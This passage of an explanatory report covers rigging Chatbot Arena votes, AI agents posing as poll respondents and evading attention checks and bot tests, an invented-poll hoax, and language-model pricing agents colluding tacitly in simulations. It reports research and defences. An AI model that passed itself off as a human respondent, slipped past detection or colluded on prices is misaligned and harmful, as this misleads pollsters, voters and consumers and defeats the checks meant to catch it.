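The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that model A beats model B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

where *R*A and *R*B are their ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. Arena's software chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

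On a leaderboard with only two models, if A has won 490 votes and B 510, B leads by about 7 rating points, and 21 extra votes for A would reverse the order. If A had won 360 and B 640, A would need 281 extra votes. Models are therefore easiest to reorder when their scores are close or they have few votes.

On a leaderboard with more than a hundred models, a vote can also affect models that weren't in the comparison. If model B loses to model A, B's rating falls. The rating of a third model that earned it mainly by beating B then falls too, because those wins now count for less.

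### Two simulated attacks

Anonymity is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite model, but a model's writing habits can identify it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers, from Google and several universities, then added false votes to a copy of Arena's past voting data. The simulated attacker voted only when one of the two answers seemed to come from the chosen model.

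| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

About a thousand votes could change a model's position, but an attacker would have to submit tens of thousands of prompts to cast them, because the target model rarely appeared.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who voted in every comparison for whichever result would help a target model. Because the models' ratings are connected, the attacker could help the target even by voting on two other models. The researchers found that adding a few hundred of these votes to about 1.7 million historical ones, covering 129 models, could be enough to improve a model's rank.

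Larger gains took far more votes. In the main tests, 20,000 false votes, about 1.2% of the historical total, raised a model by roughly ten places. The gain was about four places when the attacker voted only for the target. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

The vote counts in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their figures correspond to the prompts in the table. Their main tests also used models ranked well below the top, such as one that started in 92nd place.

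In both studies, ordinary programs applied fixed voting rules to stored data. AI agents would not reduce the number of votes needed for a real attack, but they could make it harder to spot by writing varied prompts and voting sensibly in comparisons that didn't matter to their operator.

### Arena's defences

Arena already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how quickly people could vote and had a system for finding malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. After the Google and university researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena worked with them on further protection. By January 2025 it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA test. At that time, it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. But *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a small test in October 2024 in which researchers got automated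 queries past the live site's bot checks.

These defences work mainly by raising the attacker's costs, which are

(accounts × price per account) + (prompts × cost per prompt) + set-up

The Google and university researchers estimated that the set-up would cost $440, almost the entire cost of an attack on an unprotected site. Limits on each account force the attacker to obtain more accounts, and logins make each account more expensive. The researchers estimated that if Arena also ignored repeated prompts, an attacker would have to spend about $2.20 preparing each new prompt. Moving a model from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. That figure may be too high, because Min and colleagues' software could often identify models from prompts it had not seen in training.

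Filtering individual votes is harder. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote against a model that was expected to win at least 70% of the time. The attacker still gained six or seven places, and the filter would also discard honest votes for the weaker model. A site can instead look for users whose overall preferences are unusual, but an attacker can hide by following the public ranking in most comparisons.

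Castle, which sells bot detection, wrote in the summer of 2026 that Arena has defences against automated and coordinated voting, but that the published studies can't show what an attack would cost today.

### A contract that settles on the leaderboard

Castle also describes a Polymarket contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. It pays according to which company's model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31. Somebody with no connection to any AI company could therefore profit from false votes.

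If an attack cost $99,000 and raised one company's chance of finishing first by 50 percentage points, a bettor would need 198,000 contracts paying $1 each to break even, ignoring trading costs and penalties. If the same attack cost $440, 880 contracts would be enough.

Like Polymarket's original Bitcoin contract, this contract settles on a single reading. A last-minute burst of votes would have less effect on Arena, because the ranking includes votes from earlier months. But false votes can build up over weeks, and they count until Arena finds them. The ranking of a model released in December would be the easiest to change, since the model would have few votes and Arena may show new models more often.

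### Filters and sceptical readers

Removing false votes must make crude attacks less effective, but a manipulator cares only about how many votes survive and for how long. Platforms may reply that they remove most false votes before anyone relies on them. Reddit said in July 2026 that it was revoking nearly two million a day, according to Castle. Amazon's deletions, however, were well targeted and still came too late to prevent the extra sales.

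The other reply is that people know about fake reviews and discount the scores. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, found that participants rated reviews as less useful when told that AI had written them, but rated AI-written reviews as highly as human ones when told that a human had written them. The penalty largely disappeared when the researchers described a review as based on a verified experience. That assurance is weak protection when sellers can refund reviewers for real purchases, as they did on Amazon.

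Sceptical readers can still see the manipulated products first. In the Amazon study, products whose sellers bought reviews moved up the search results and largely kept their positions for at least two months after the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even as the products' ratings and sales fell.

Discounting every score by the same amount would also penalise honest sellers. If shoppers assume that all scores are 0.4 stars too high, they will treat an honest 4.2 as 3.8. An honest seller with 50 reviews could get back to an apparent 4.2 by buying 50 five-star reviews.

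## Opinion polls, AI respondents and invented results

An opinion poll often has fewer respondents than a popular product has reviews. National polls in the United States typically question one or two thousand people, so a few dozen false respondents could change which candidate leads. In 2025 a political scientist built an AI agent that could pass as a respondent, and survey researchers have since argued about how many agents are already doing so. In August 2026 a 21-year-old got poll results into the news without questioning anyone.

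### How an online poll works

Most cheap polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a company to answer surveys for small payments. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) gives the pay for a standard survey as $1.50. Pollsters include quality checks, such as a question that tells people to pick a particular answer, and discard the responses of anyone who fails them.

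The remaining sample rarely resembles the electorate, so the pollster weights it. If people under 30 make up 15% of voters but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts 1.5 times and everyone else's counts slightly less.

In a probability sample, the pollster draws addresses or names at random from a register, such as the voter roll, and contacts them by letter, phone or visit. This costs more than an opt-in poll, and many people don't reply, but a manipulator can't add invented people to the sample by signing them up. Westwood thinks polls drawn from addresses are probably immune to false respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* also rates the threat much higher where an AI can opt in. A person the pollster picked might still let a chatbot answer.

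### How few false answers reverse a lead

If 510 of 1,000 respondents favour candidate A and 490 favour B, a manipulator can put B ahead by 511 to 510 by adding 21 false answers for B.

If the pollster stops at 1,000 answers, each false answer takes the place of a genuine one, but the result is nearly the same. When A's lead among genuine respondents is *L* and a share *f* of the sample is false, the published lead is

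(1 − *f*)*L* − *f*

This reaches zero when *f* = *L*/(1 + *L*). For a two-point lead, that is just under 2% of the sample.

A random sample of 1,000 honest respondents has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share and about six on the gap between them. The 21 false answers change each share by only about one point, so nobody could tell from a single poll whether manipulation or chance had caused the shift. Averaging ten such polls reduces the sampling error on the gap to about two points, but it doesn't reduce the error from false answers if all ten polls contain the same proportion of them.

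Weighting can make a false answer count for more. Suppose that young men are 12% of voters but only 40 of a poll's 1,000 respondents, that those 40 are evenly split between candidates A and B, and that A leads by two points after weighting. Adding nine fake respondents who claim to be young men and favour B would put B ahead. Weighting also limits the effect, because young men still count for 12% of the result however many fake ones join the sample.

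### Westwood's AI respondent

Westwood's agent answered surveys as an invented person with a fixed age, income, education and home state. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Westwood tested it on 20 attention checks from the research literature, running each check 300 times with a new persona each time. The agent passed all but ten of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). Completing a typical survey cost about five cents.

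To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of these answers without entering them on a web page, so the pass rate measures the content of the answers and not whether the agent's typing would have looked human.

The share of agents choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97% when Westwood told them to favour the Republicans, and fell to 1% when he told them to favour the Democrats. The party allegiances they reported hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the manipulation.

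Westwood then calculated what such agents could have done to seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false answers per poll would have changed which candidate led. These numbers are small because the race was close, and they correspond to leads of roughly one to three points. Pushing the new leader's advantage outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false answers. Westwood seems to have used the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between the candidates is larger, so a lead outside it would have taken more false answers.

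The operator would spend $2.60 on 52 answers at five cents each, and the panel would pay $78 for them at $1.50 each. By contrast, the Amazon seller in the earlier example paid about $19 for each false review, and someone who pushes a market price expects to lose money on the trades.

However, these sums leave out the accounts an operator needs, and the panel also has to select those accounts for the poll. If a poll draws 1,000 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an operator needs about 2,100 accounts to expect 21 in the sample. Westwood's agents never entered a real poll, so the study doesn't show that anyone could keep that many accounts active.

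Agents could also distort a poll without a manipulator or a common plan, if their answers are correlated. Before Westwood gave any partisan instruction, 56% of the agents chose the Democratic candidate and 38% the Republican, although 30% of the personas were Democrats and 27% Republicans. He had no matching group of human respondents to compare them with, so it isn't clear how much of that 18-point gap came from the model. If 10% of the respondents in an evenly split poll each let such an agent answer for them, the Democrat would lead by nearly two points.

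### How many panel answers come from AI

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and ran it on seven platforms. They also gave the survey to 211 people in person to find out how often the tests flag a human by mistake. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests that worked best.

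| Source of respondents | Number | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and Prolific's rate doesn't differ significantly from the in-person rate. Some of the failures may come from people who looked up answers or pasted in text. Even so, the flagged responses changed a result. Mechanical Turk respondents on average rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys at 2.33, compared with 0.86 for in-person respondents. When the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

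Prolific has published a much lower estimate. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study used participants with good records, which should lower the rate, and Prolific funded it and built the detector. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thinks even the flagged responses mostly came from scripted bots, because the answers were poor and the chatbots he tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

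Many bad survey answers come from people. CloudResearch cofounder Leib Litman showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk workers with poor records, and 96% used Indian-English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. He then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found real people who spoke little English and answered surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

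That kind of fraud makes polls less accurate, but the people behind it have no reason to favour a candidate. A manipulator needs far fewer false respondents because they all answer the same way. Two percent of the sample can reverse a two-point lead. The tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of real people, so the share of a platform's respondents who fail could look normal during an attack. A low rate of AI use today is therefore only mildly reassuring, because pollsters still need to catch the individual false respondents.

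### Passing one survey and surviving in a panel

The survey researchers mainly object that Westwood tested the agent on his own survey. Litman compares this to taking money from a piggy bank instead of a bank vault. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases that Westwood's discussion treats as one: a person who uses a chatbot to help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates as a panel member without human help. An agent of the third kind has to build up a believable history while the panel company compares its devices and behaviour with those of other members. Nobody in this dispute has shown agents doing this at the scale needed to change a poll's result.

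*PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The objection is still sound, and it identifies the expensive part of an attack. It applies less well to companies that supply survey respondents from many outside sources, because those companies know less about each person's past.

The distinction also matters when reading high estimates of AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may only have wanted a translation or better wording. A respondent who gets help with a paragraph about climate policy can still click on the candidate they prefer, so this kind of help is a bigger problem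 for psychologists than for election pollsters.

### Which defences worked

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the most useful single test looked at how respondents typed. It flagged every response from commercial agents working alone and no one in the in-person group. Other good tests used instructions that only software would read, or tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for a person. Several tests were useless, either because agents passed them as easily as people did or because more than 16% of people failed them.

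Experts built six agents to complete a survey they had not seen, and the five best tests caught all of them. The tests were less reliable when a person helped a commercial agent, and a third of the responses from one such pairing passed. An agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them was never caught, although the designer did not try to defeat Google's reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

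Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are probably rare because running them loses money. That should deter people who answer surveys for a living, but a manipulator who wants to change a headline might be willing to pay $131 for 21 answers. The better protection is that outsiders don't normally know which tests a survey contains, and the researchers advise pollsters to keep changing them.

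Pollsters also need to use several tests at once. After their pilot, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added other checks. Sixteen participants, 1.6% of the total, then gave a keyword from text that people couldn't see, but only two of the sixteen had low reCAPTCHA scores. A few other participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

Checking identity documents would make accounts harder to obtain. Westwood points out that it would raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive topics, and would not guarantee that a human completes the survey. He suggests that researchers who need high assurance go back to address-based samples or face-to-face interviews.

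### The polls that Median Strategies invented

| Date in August 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the month | Median Strategies, an unknown firm, appeared on social media and promised "Trustworthy polling, rebuilt". |
| August 13 | It published a poll of the Los Angeles mayoral race with Karen Bass well ahead of Nithya Raman. The *California Post* ran a story that night. |
| August 17 | After questions from the *Los Angeles Times* reporter Noah Goldberg, the firm admitted that it had made up the results and withdrew all its polls. |
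| August 20 | *The Guardian* identified the author as Rahil Prakash, a recent college graduate. |

The firm also published invented polls of the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada. In the Wisconsin Democratic primary, it put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who went on to win. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) notes that the poll fitted the general view of Hong as the favourite, which probably made it easier to believe.

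The Los Angeles numbers, 50% for Bass and 39% for Raman, were more surprising because Bass had low approval ratings. Her campaign still posted the poll as evidence of momentum. Several local television and radio stations also believed the poll was real, according to Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026).

Some details of the poll were suspicious. NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’* describes a three-page document with one sentence on methods. Mediaite's *Inside the Fake Polling Firm Delivering Fake Data* reports that the firm claimed a margin of error of 4.1 points with just over 500 respondents, but a margin that small normally requires about 570.

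The *New York Times* and the polling aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked the firm for missing information, such as who ran it, got no answer and left its polls out of their averages (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*). Real Clear Politics did not list the polls either, but aggregation accounts on social media shared them.

Prakash told *The Guardian* that he wanted to see whether fake polls could spread that easily. Berkemeyer reports in *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* that Prakash used AI to create the firm. But one person chose the numbers and published them, and nothing suggests that he used a swarm of agents.

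### Whether the betting markets reacted

Many people assumed that Prakash had bet on the races, which he denies. He has a Kalshi account, but two people who knew about his trades told NPR that the company found no bets on the races he had polled. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, but this is weaker evidence because people can trade anonymously on Polymarket's overseas site.

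Kalshi presented the episode as a success. Its spokesman Jack Such said "the markets barely reacted at all", and added that traders lose money if they act on bad information. The prices only partly support this:

| Contract on Bass winning | Before the poll | Soon after | Peak before the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 64.3 cents | 65.9 cents | 67.2 cents |
| Polymarket | 61 cents | – | 70 cents |

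These figures come from The American Prospect. Peoples and colleagues likewise report a rise of about two cents on Kalshi within 15 minutes. They also found that roughly twenty Polymarket accounts bought thousands of Bass contracts six minutes after a post about the poll. The typical trade in that market that week had been under $10.

"Barely reacted" fairly describes Kalshi's own market, but not Polymarket's. Polymarket's price took four days to peak, and other news may have contributed. But both contracts covered the same election, so real news should have moved them by similar amounts. Polymarket's price rose three times as far as Kalshi's, which suggests that a few buyers had an outsized effect in a thin market.

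The Wisconsin and Nevada polls caused no visible movement in either market. In Wisconsin this is little evidence that traders were sceptical of the poll, because Kalshi traders already considered Crowley a long shot and the invented result agreed with them.

People play hoaxes for attention, so The American Prospect goes too far when it argues that manipulating a prediction market is the only conceivable motive for a fake poll. Its own search found no clear case of a large purchase followed by a sale. The profit would also have been small, since someone who bought 10,000 Bass contracts on Polymarket at 61 cents and sold them all at 70 would have made $900. It would have been hard to find buyers for $7,000 worth of contracts when most people were trading less than $10 at a time.

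### Corrupting a poll or inventing one

If a genuine online poll of 500 people were evenly split, a manipulator would have to add about 62 false respondents, and get them all past the panel's checks, to give Bass an 11-point lead. Prakash needed only a website to publish such a lead, as long as readers didn't question it.

But a corrupted poll would have been harder to expose than an invented one, which can be discredited as soon as somebody asks who conducted it. The corrupted poll would carry the name of an established pollster, who could describe the methods truthfully and hand over the individual answers. The *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne would have had no obvious reason to reject it, and the pollster might never find out that it was corrupted.

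That advantage may shrink, because an AI model can now write a detailed methods statement and invent 500 sets of answers to go with it. Mary Radcliffe, who screens polls for FiftyPlusOne, admitted that Median Strategies "could have come up with plausible answers" to her questions. Aggregators could instead ask the company that supplied the respondents to confirm that the survey took place.

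## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

The manipulators in the earlier cases all wanted to change a number. A price can also mislead people because sellers avoid competing, even if none of them cares what people infer from it. In simulated markets, AI agents that set prices often avoid competing without exchanging messages. This tacit collusion is easiest with few sellers, so it is a more likely explanation for the behavior of a few large agents than for that of thousands of small ones.

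### When a price cut stops paying

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each, and both set a new price every week. There are 100 potential customers, and a shop that charges *p* sells

100 × *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of *e*^((2 − price)/0.25) over all shops)

The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Economists have used this formula, with these numbers, in most of the experiments on pricing agents.

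If both shops charge $1.47, each makes $22.29 a week, and neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. This is the Nash benchmark, the usual yardstick for competition. If both charge $1.92, each makes $33.75, the most they can earn together. But a shop that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 makes $41.17 that week, because it takes many of the other's customers.

The shops can sustain the high price if each expects the other to punish a price cut. In the simplest form of punishment, called the grim trigger, both shops charge $1.92 until one charges less, and then both charge $1.47 forever. Whether a price cut is profitable depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a dollar next week is worth today. δ is 0 for a shop that cares only about this week and close to 1 for a patient shop.

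Let *c* be the weekly profit from colluding, *d* the profit in the week of the price cut (the deviation), and *n* the competitive profit. A shop that keeps colluding earns

*c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − δ)

A shop that cuts its price earns *d* once and *n* from then on:

*d* + δ*n*/(1 − δ)

Colluding is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *n*)

For the two shops, this is (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29), or 0.39. Collusion can therefore last even if both shops value a dollar earned next week at only 40 cents today.

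The formula assumes that the other shop always notices a price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend it to a rival that notices with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *c* + ρ(*c* − *n*))

The two shops need a δ of at least 0.56 if the rival notices half of all price cuts, and at least 0.87 if it notices one in ten.

Collusion can last under these conditions, but it may never start. Two very patient shops could also charge $1.47 forever, since neither gains by raising its price alone. Only experiments can show which outcome a particular pricing program will reach.

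### Q-learning programs and German petrol stations

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether pricing programs would keep prices high without an agreement. They used Q-learning, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the expected profit from each possible price after each combination of recent prices, and updates it as results come in. Pairs of these programs ended up charging more than the competitive price (the Nash benchmark). If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

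Such programs need a lot of practice. Keppo and colleagues trained theirs until the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Few businesses could afford to experiment with their prices for that long. Some economists also argue that the programs may charge high prices only because they stop experimenting too early, rather than because they have learned to punish price cuts.

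The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That pattern fits tacit collusion, because software that simply set better prices should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. The stations used ordinary pricing software, not AI agents built on language models.

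### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in the market Calvano and colleagues had used. Their main experiments used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but never the demand formula. It could also write notes to itself for the next period. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating or punishing a competitor. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them the competitor was a program.

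The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, in 21 runs each. One told the agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged them to experiment and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices over the last 50 periods averaged $1.69 when agents were encouraged to experiment, 15% above the Nash benchmark. They were significantly higher when agents were told not to undermine profitability, and sometimes exceeded $1.92.

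The second version did not tell the agents anything new. When the researchers asked agents given either version whether a lower price would sell more, all of them said yes. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. A business owner could therefore raise the chance of collusion by choosing a harmless-looking sentence, without intending to or finding out.

In the latest version of the study, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues added a test of the newer GPT-5.2 with the first set of instructions. Its prices averaged $1.79, and its profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the maximum. The wording of the instructions also affected bids in simulated auctions. Bidders often bid well below the item's value when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but bid almost the full value when told that higher bids win more often.

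The effect is weaker in some models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again led to higher prices, but the second led to average prices slightly below the Nash benchmark.

It is less clear that the agents in these experiments were following anything like a grim trigger. With the first version of the instructions, when one GPT-4 agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other charged only about 1 cent less in the next period, on average. A grim trigger would require a drop from $1.92 to $1.47. Some evidence suggests that fear of retaliation played a part, since agents charged about 4 cents more when the researchers replaced the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. To find out whether an agent punishes a price cut, researchers have to force its competitor to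 make one.

### Impatience and missing data

The sellers in these experiments mostly had the same model, instructions and information. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's instructions stated its discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The table shows averages over ten runs.

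| Two sellers | Average price | Above the Nash benchmark of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its competitor's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |

The first two rows fit the grim trigger condition, which two sellers with a δ of 0.95 easily meet and two with a δ of 0 do not. But one impatient seller should be enough to bring the price all the way down to $1.47, and the price stayed above that.

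The demand formula suggests why. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. At those prices, the impatient agent makes about $29.70 per period, and no other price would earn it more than about $30, so it has almost no reason to charge less, even without a threat of retaliation. The patient agent makes about $26.30, which is also more than the $22.29 it would make at competitive prices. Some of the price increase could therefore come from one seller setting a high price and the other profiting by staying just below it, which is not tacit collusion in the strict sense.

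In a typical run where only one agent could see its competitor's past prices, the other agent settled at $1.60 and did not respond to attempts to raise the price. The agent that could see past prices stopped trying and undercut it at $1.55. This fits the formula with ρ, since an agent that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (October 2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found a similar contrast. In their main simulated market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a new price every period and saw the full history of their competitor's prices still kept prices high. Agents that chose a range of prices only once every 25 periods, based on summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. The two groups of agents differed in several ways,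 so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in prices came from the missing price history.

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model set a steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. But when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices fluctuated for all 1,000 periods and ended only 2% to 8% above the benchmark.

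Differences between agents may matter less with newer models. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, running each pairing five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the Nash benchmark. The figure fell only to 36% when one agent was impatient, and to 42% when one could not see earlier prices.

The 57% figure, however, corresponds to a price of $2.31, which is so high that many customers buy nothing. Each seller would make about $24 per period, hardly more than under competition. Sellers can therefore end up with high prices because they are all making the same mistake, as well as because they have reached a profitable understanding.

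### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues also added more patient agents to the market. They compared all the prices with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table adds the correct competitive price for each market and the smallest discount factor at which a grim-trigger strategy could sustain the most profitable price.

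| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price with this many sellers | Above that price | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | 0.62 |

With the correct benchmarks, collusion still weakens after the third seller, but less steeply. With five agents, prices did not quite return to the competitive level. The agents never settled on a price within 1,000 periods, and the $1.51 is the average of the lowest price at the end of each run.

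Three agents did better than two and charged exactly $2.00, the price that maximises their combined profit. It may have helped that $2.00 is a round number that several agents could arrive at independently. The three agents took 208 periods on average to settle, about as long as two, while four took 542.

All these agents had a discount factor of 0.95, well above the 0.62 that five sellers need to collude, so the five agents were patient enough. Their difficulty was probably in finding a common price. Each of two sellers can tell what the other is doing from a single price, but an agent with four rivals has to work out whether a lower price is an attack, an experiment or a response to another seller.

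*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, September 2026) studied nine models. All three proprietary models still charged more than the Nash benchmark when the researchers added a third seller. A newcomer that doesn't try to cooperate may do more to restore competition. Garra tested three remedies, and adding a seller that set its prices at random was the most effective.

### Four sellers, four companies' models

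In Lee's autumn 2026 experiment, four sellers colluded much more successfully than Keppo and colleagues' agents did. Lee used cheap models from four companies and ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run. Lee measured the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means the highest possible joint profit.

| Four sellers | Share of the possible gain |
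|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% |
| All Gemini | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 24% |
| All GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each model | 2% |

The Claude agents usually settled on a price within 15 periods. The GPT agents made lower profits than they would have under competition because they charged too much, $2.62 on average, and never settled on a price.

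Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. On average, mixed markets captured 31% of the possible gain and single-model markets 40%, a difference that chance could explain. Only the market with one of each model captured clearly less than the single-model markets. Requiring competitors to buy their pricing agents from different companies therefore might not prevent collusion, especially if there were only two suppliers.

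Much of the difference between markets came from the agents' opening prices. In every run, each Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and each Claude agent at $2.50. In most runs, the agents lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and rarely changed them afterwards. But in four of the all-Gemini runs, they settled at their opening price of $3.00, where each made less than half the competitive profit. No seller would plan for that outcome, which arose because the agents made the same first guess and stayed with it.

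The agents also didn't punish each other much for cutting prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents responded to a new price cut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged $1.79 on average and made more money than the Gemini agents, which charged $1.85. Most of the price cuts were small, and a larger one might have provoked a stronger response. Still, the agents' similar habits seem to explain the high prices in this experiment at least as much as any threat of punishment does.

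### Why a thousand agents are different

The grim trigger condition gets much harder to meet in a large market. With 100 sellers and the same demand formula, each would make about $1.46 per period at the most profitable common price. A seller that undercut the other 99 would make about $26, roughly 18 times as much. Every seller would need a discount factor of at least 0.95 for the common price to hold. With 1,000 sellers, the minimum would be 0.99.

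Fast agents may be patient enough to collude. An agent that trades every second loses almost nothing by waiting a second for its profit, so its discount factor could easily exceed 0.99. But the agents would also have to settle on a price without communicating, notice when one of a thousand accounts undercuts it, and all give up profits to punish that account. Anonymous trading makes this harder. Even five agents that could see every competitor's price failed to settle on a common price.

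If a thousand agents that seem to be independently owned push a number in the same direction, tacit collusion is a less likely explanation than a single operator controlling them or the agents running on similar models. An operator doesn't need threats to keep its agents coordinated, because they all follow its orders and it collects the combined profit. Tacit collusion is an even less likely explanation for a thousand fake reviews, because the accounts that post them aren't competing with each other.

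Thin markets are a more plausible setting, because only two or three traders may regularly post offers there. Suppose two trading agents post all the offers in a prediction market, and each learns not to undercut the other because they earn more on each trade that way. Instead of offering to buy at 38 cents and sell at 42, they offer to buy at 30 and sell at 50. The midpoint, which readers see as the odds, is still 40 cents, but it is now much easier to manipulate. Someone can move it to 49.5 cents by offering to buy one contract at 49, just below the lowest selling price. With the original offers, the same tactic would mean offering 41 cents, which would move the midpoint only to 41.5.

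### What a collusive price hides

People also read ordinary prices as evidence. If petrol becomes more expensive, drivers may conclude that oil costs more or that demand has risen. Collusion makes such conclusions unreliable. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two patient sellers charged $1.80 for a product that cost them $1. Someone who assumed they were competing would infer from the demand formula that it cost them about $1.38.

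The error can be larger when costs change. If two sellers stop colluding just as their costs rise, the price may stay the same or even fall, and an observer would miss the cost increase. The sellers can mislead observers without knowing or caring that anyone is drawing conclusions from their prices. If a prediction market settled a contract on the price they charge, they could also determine who wins the bet without placing one themselves.

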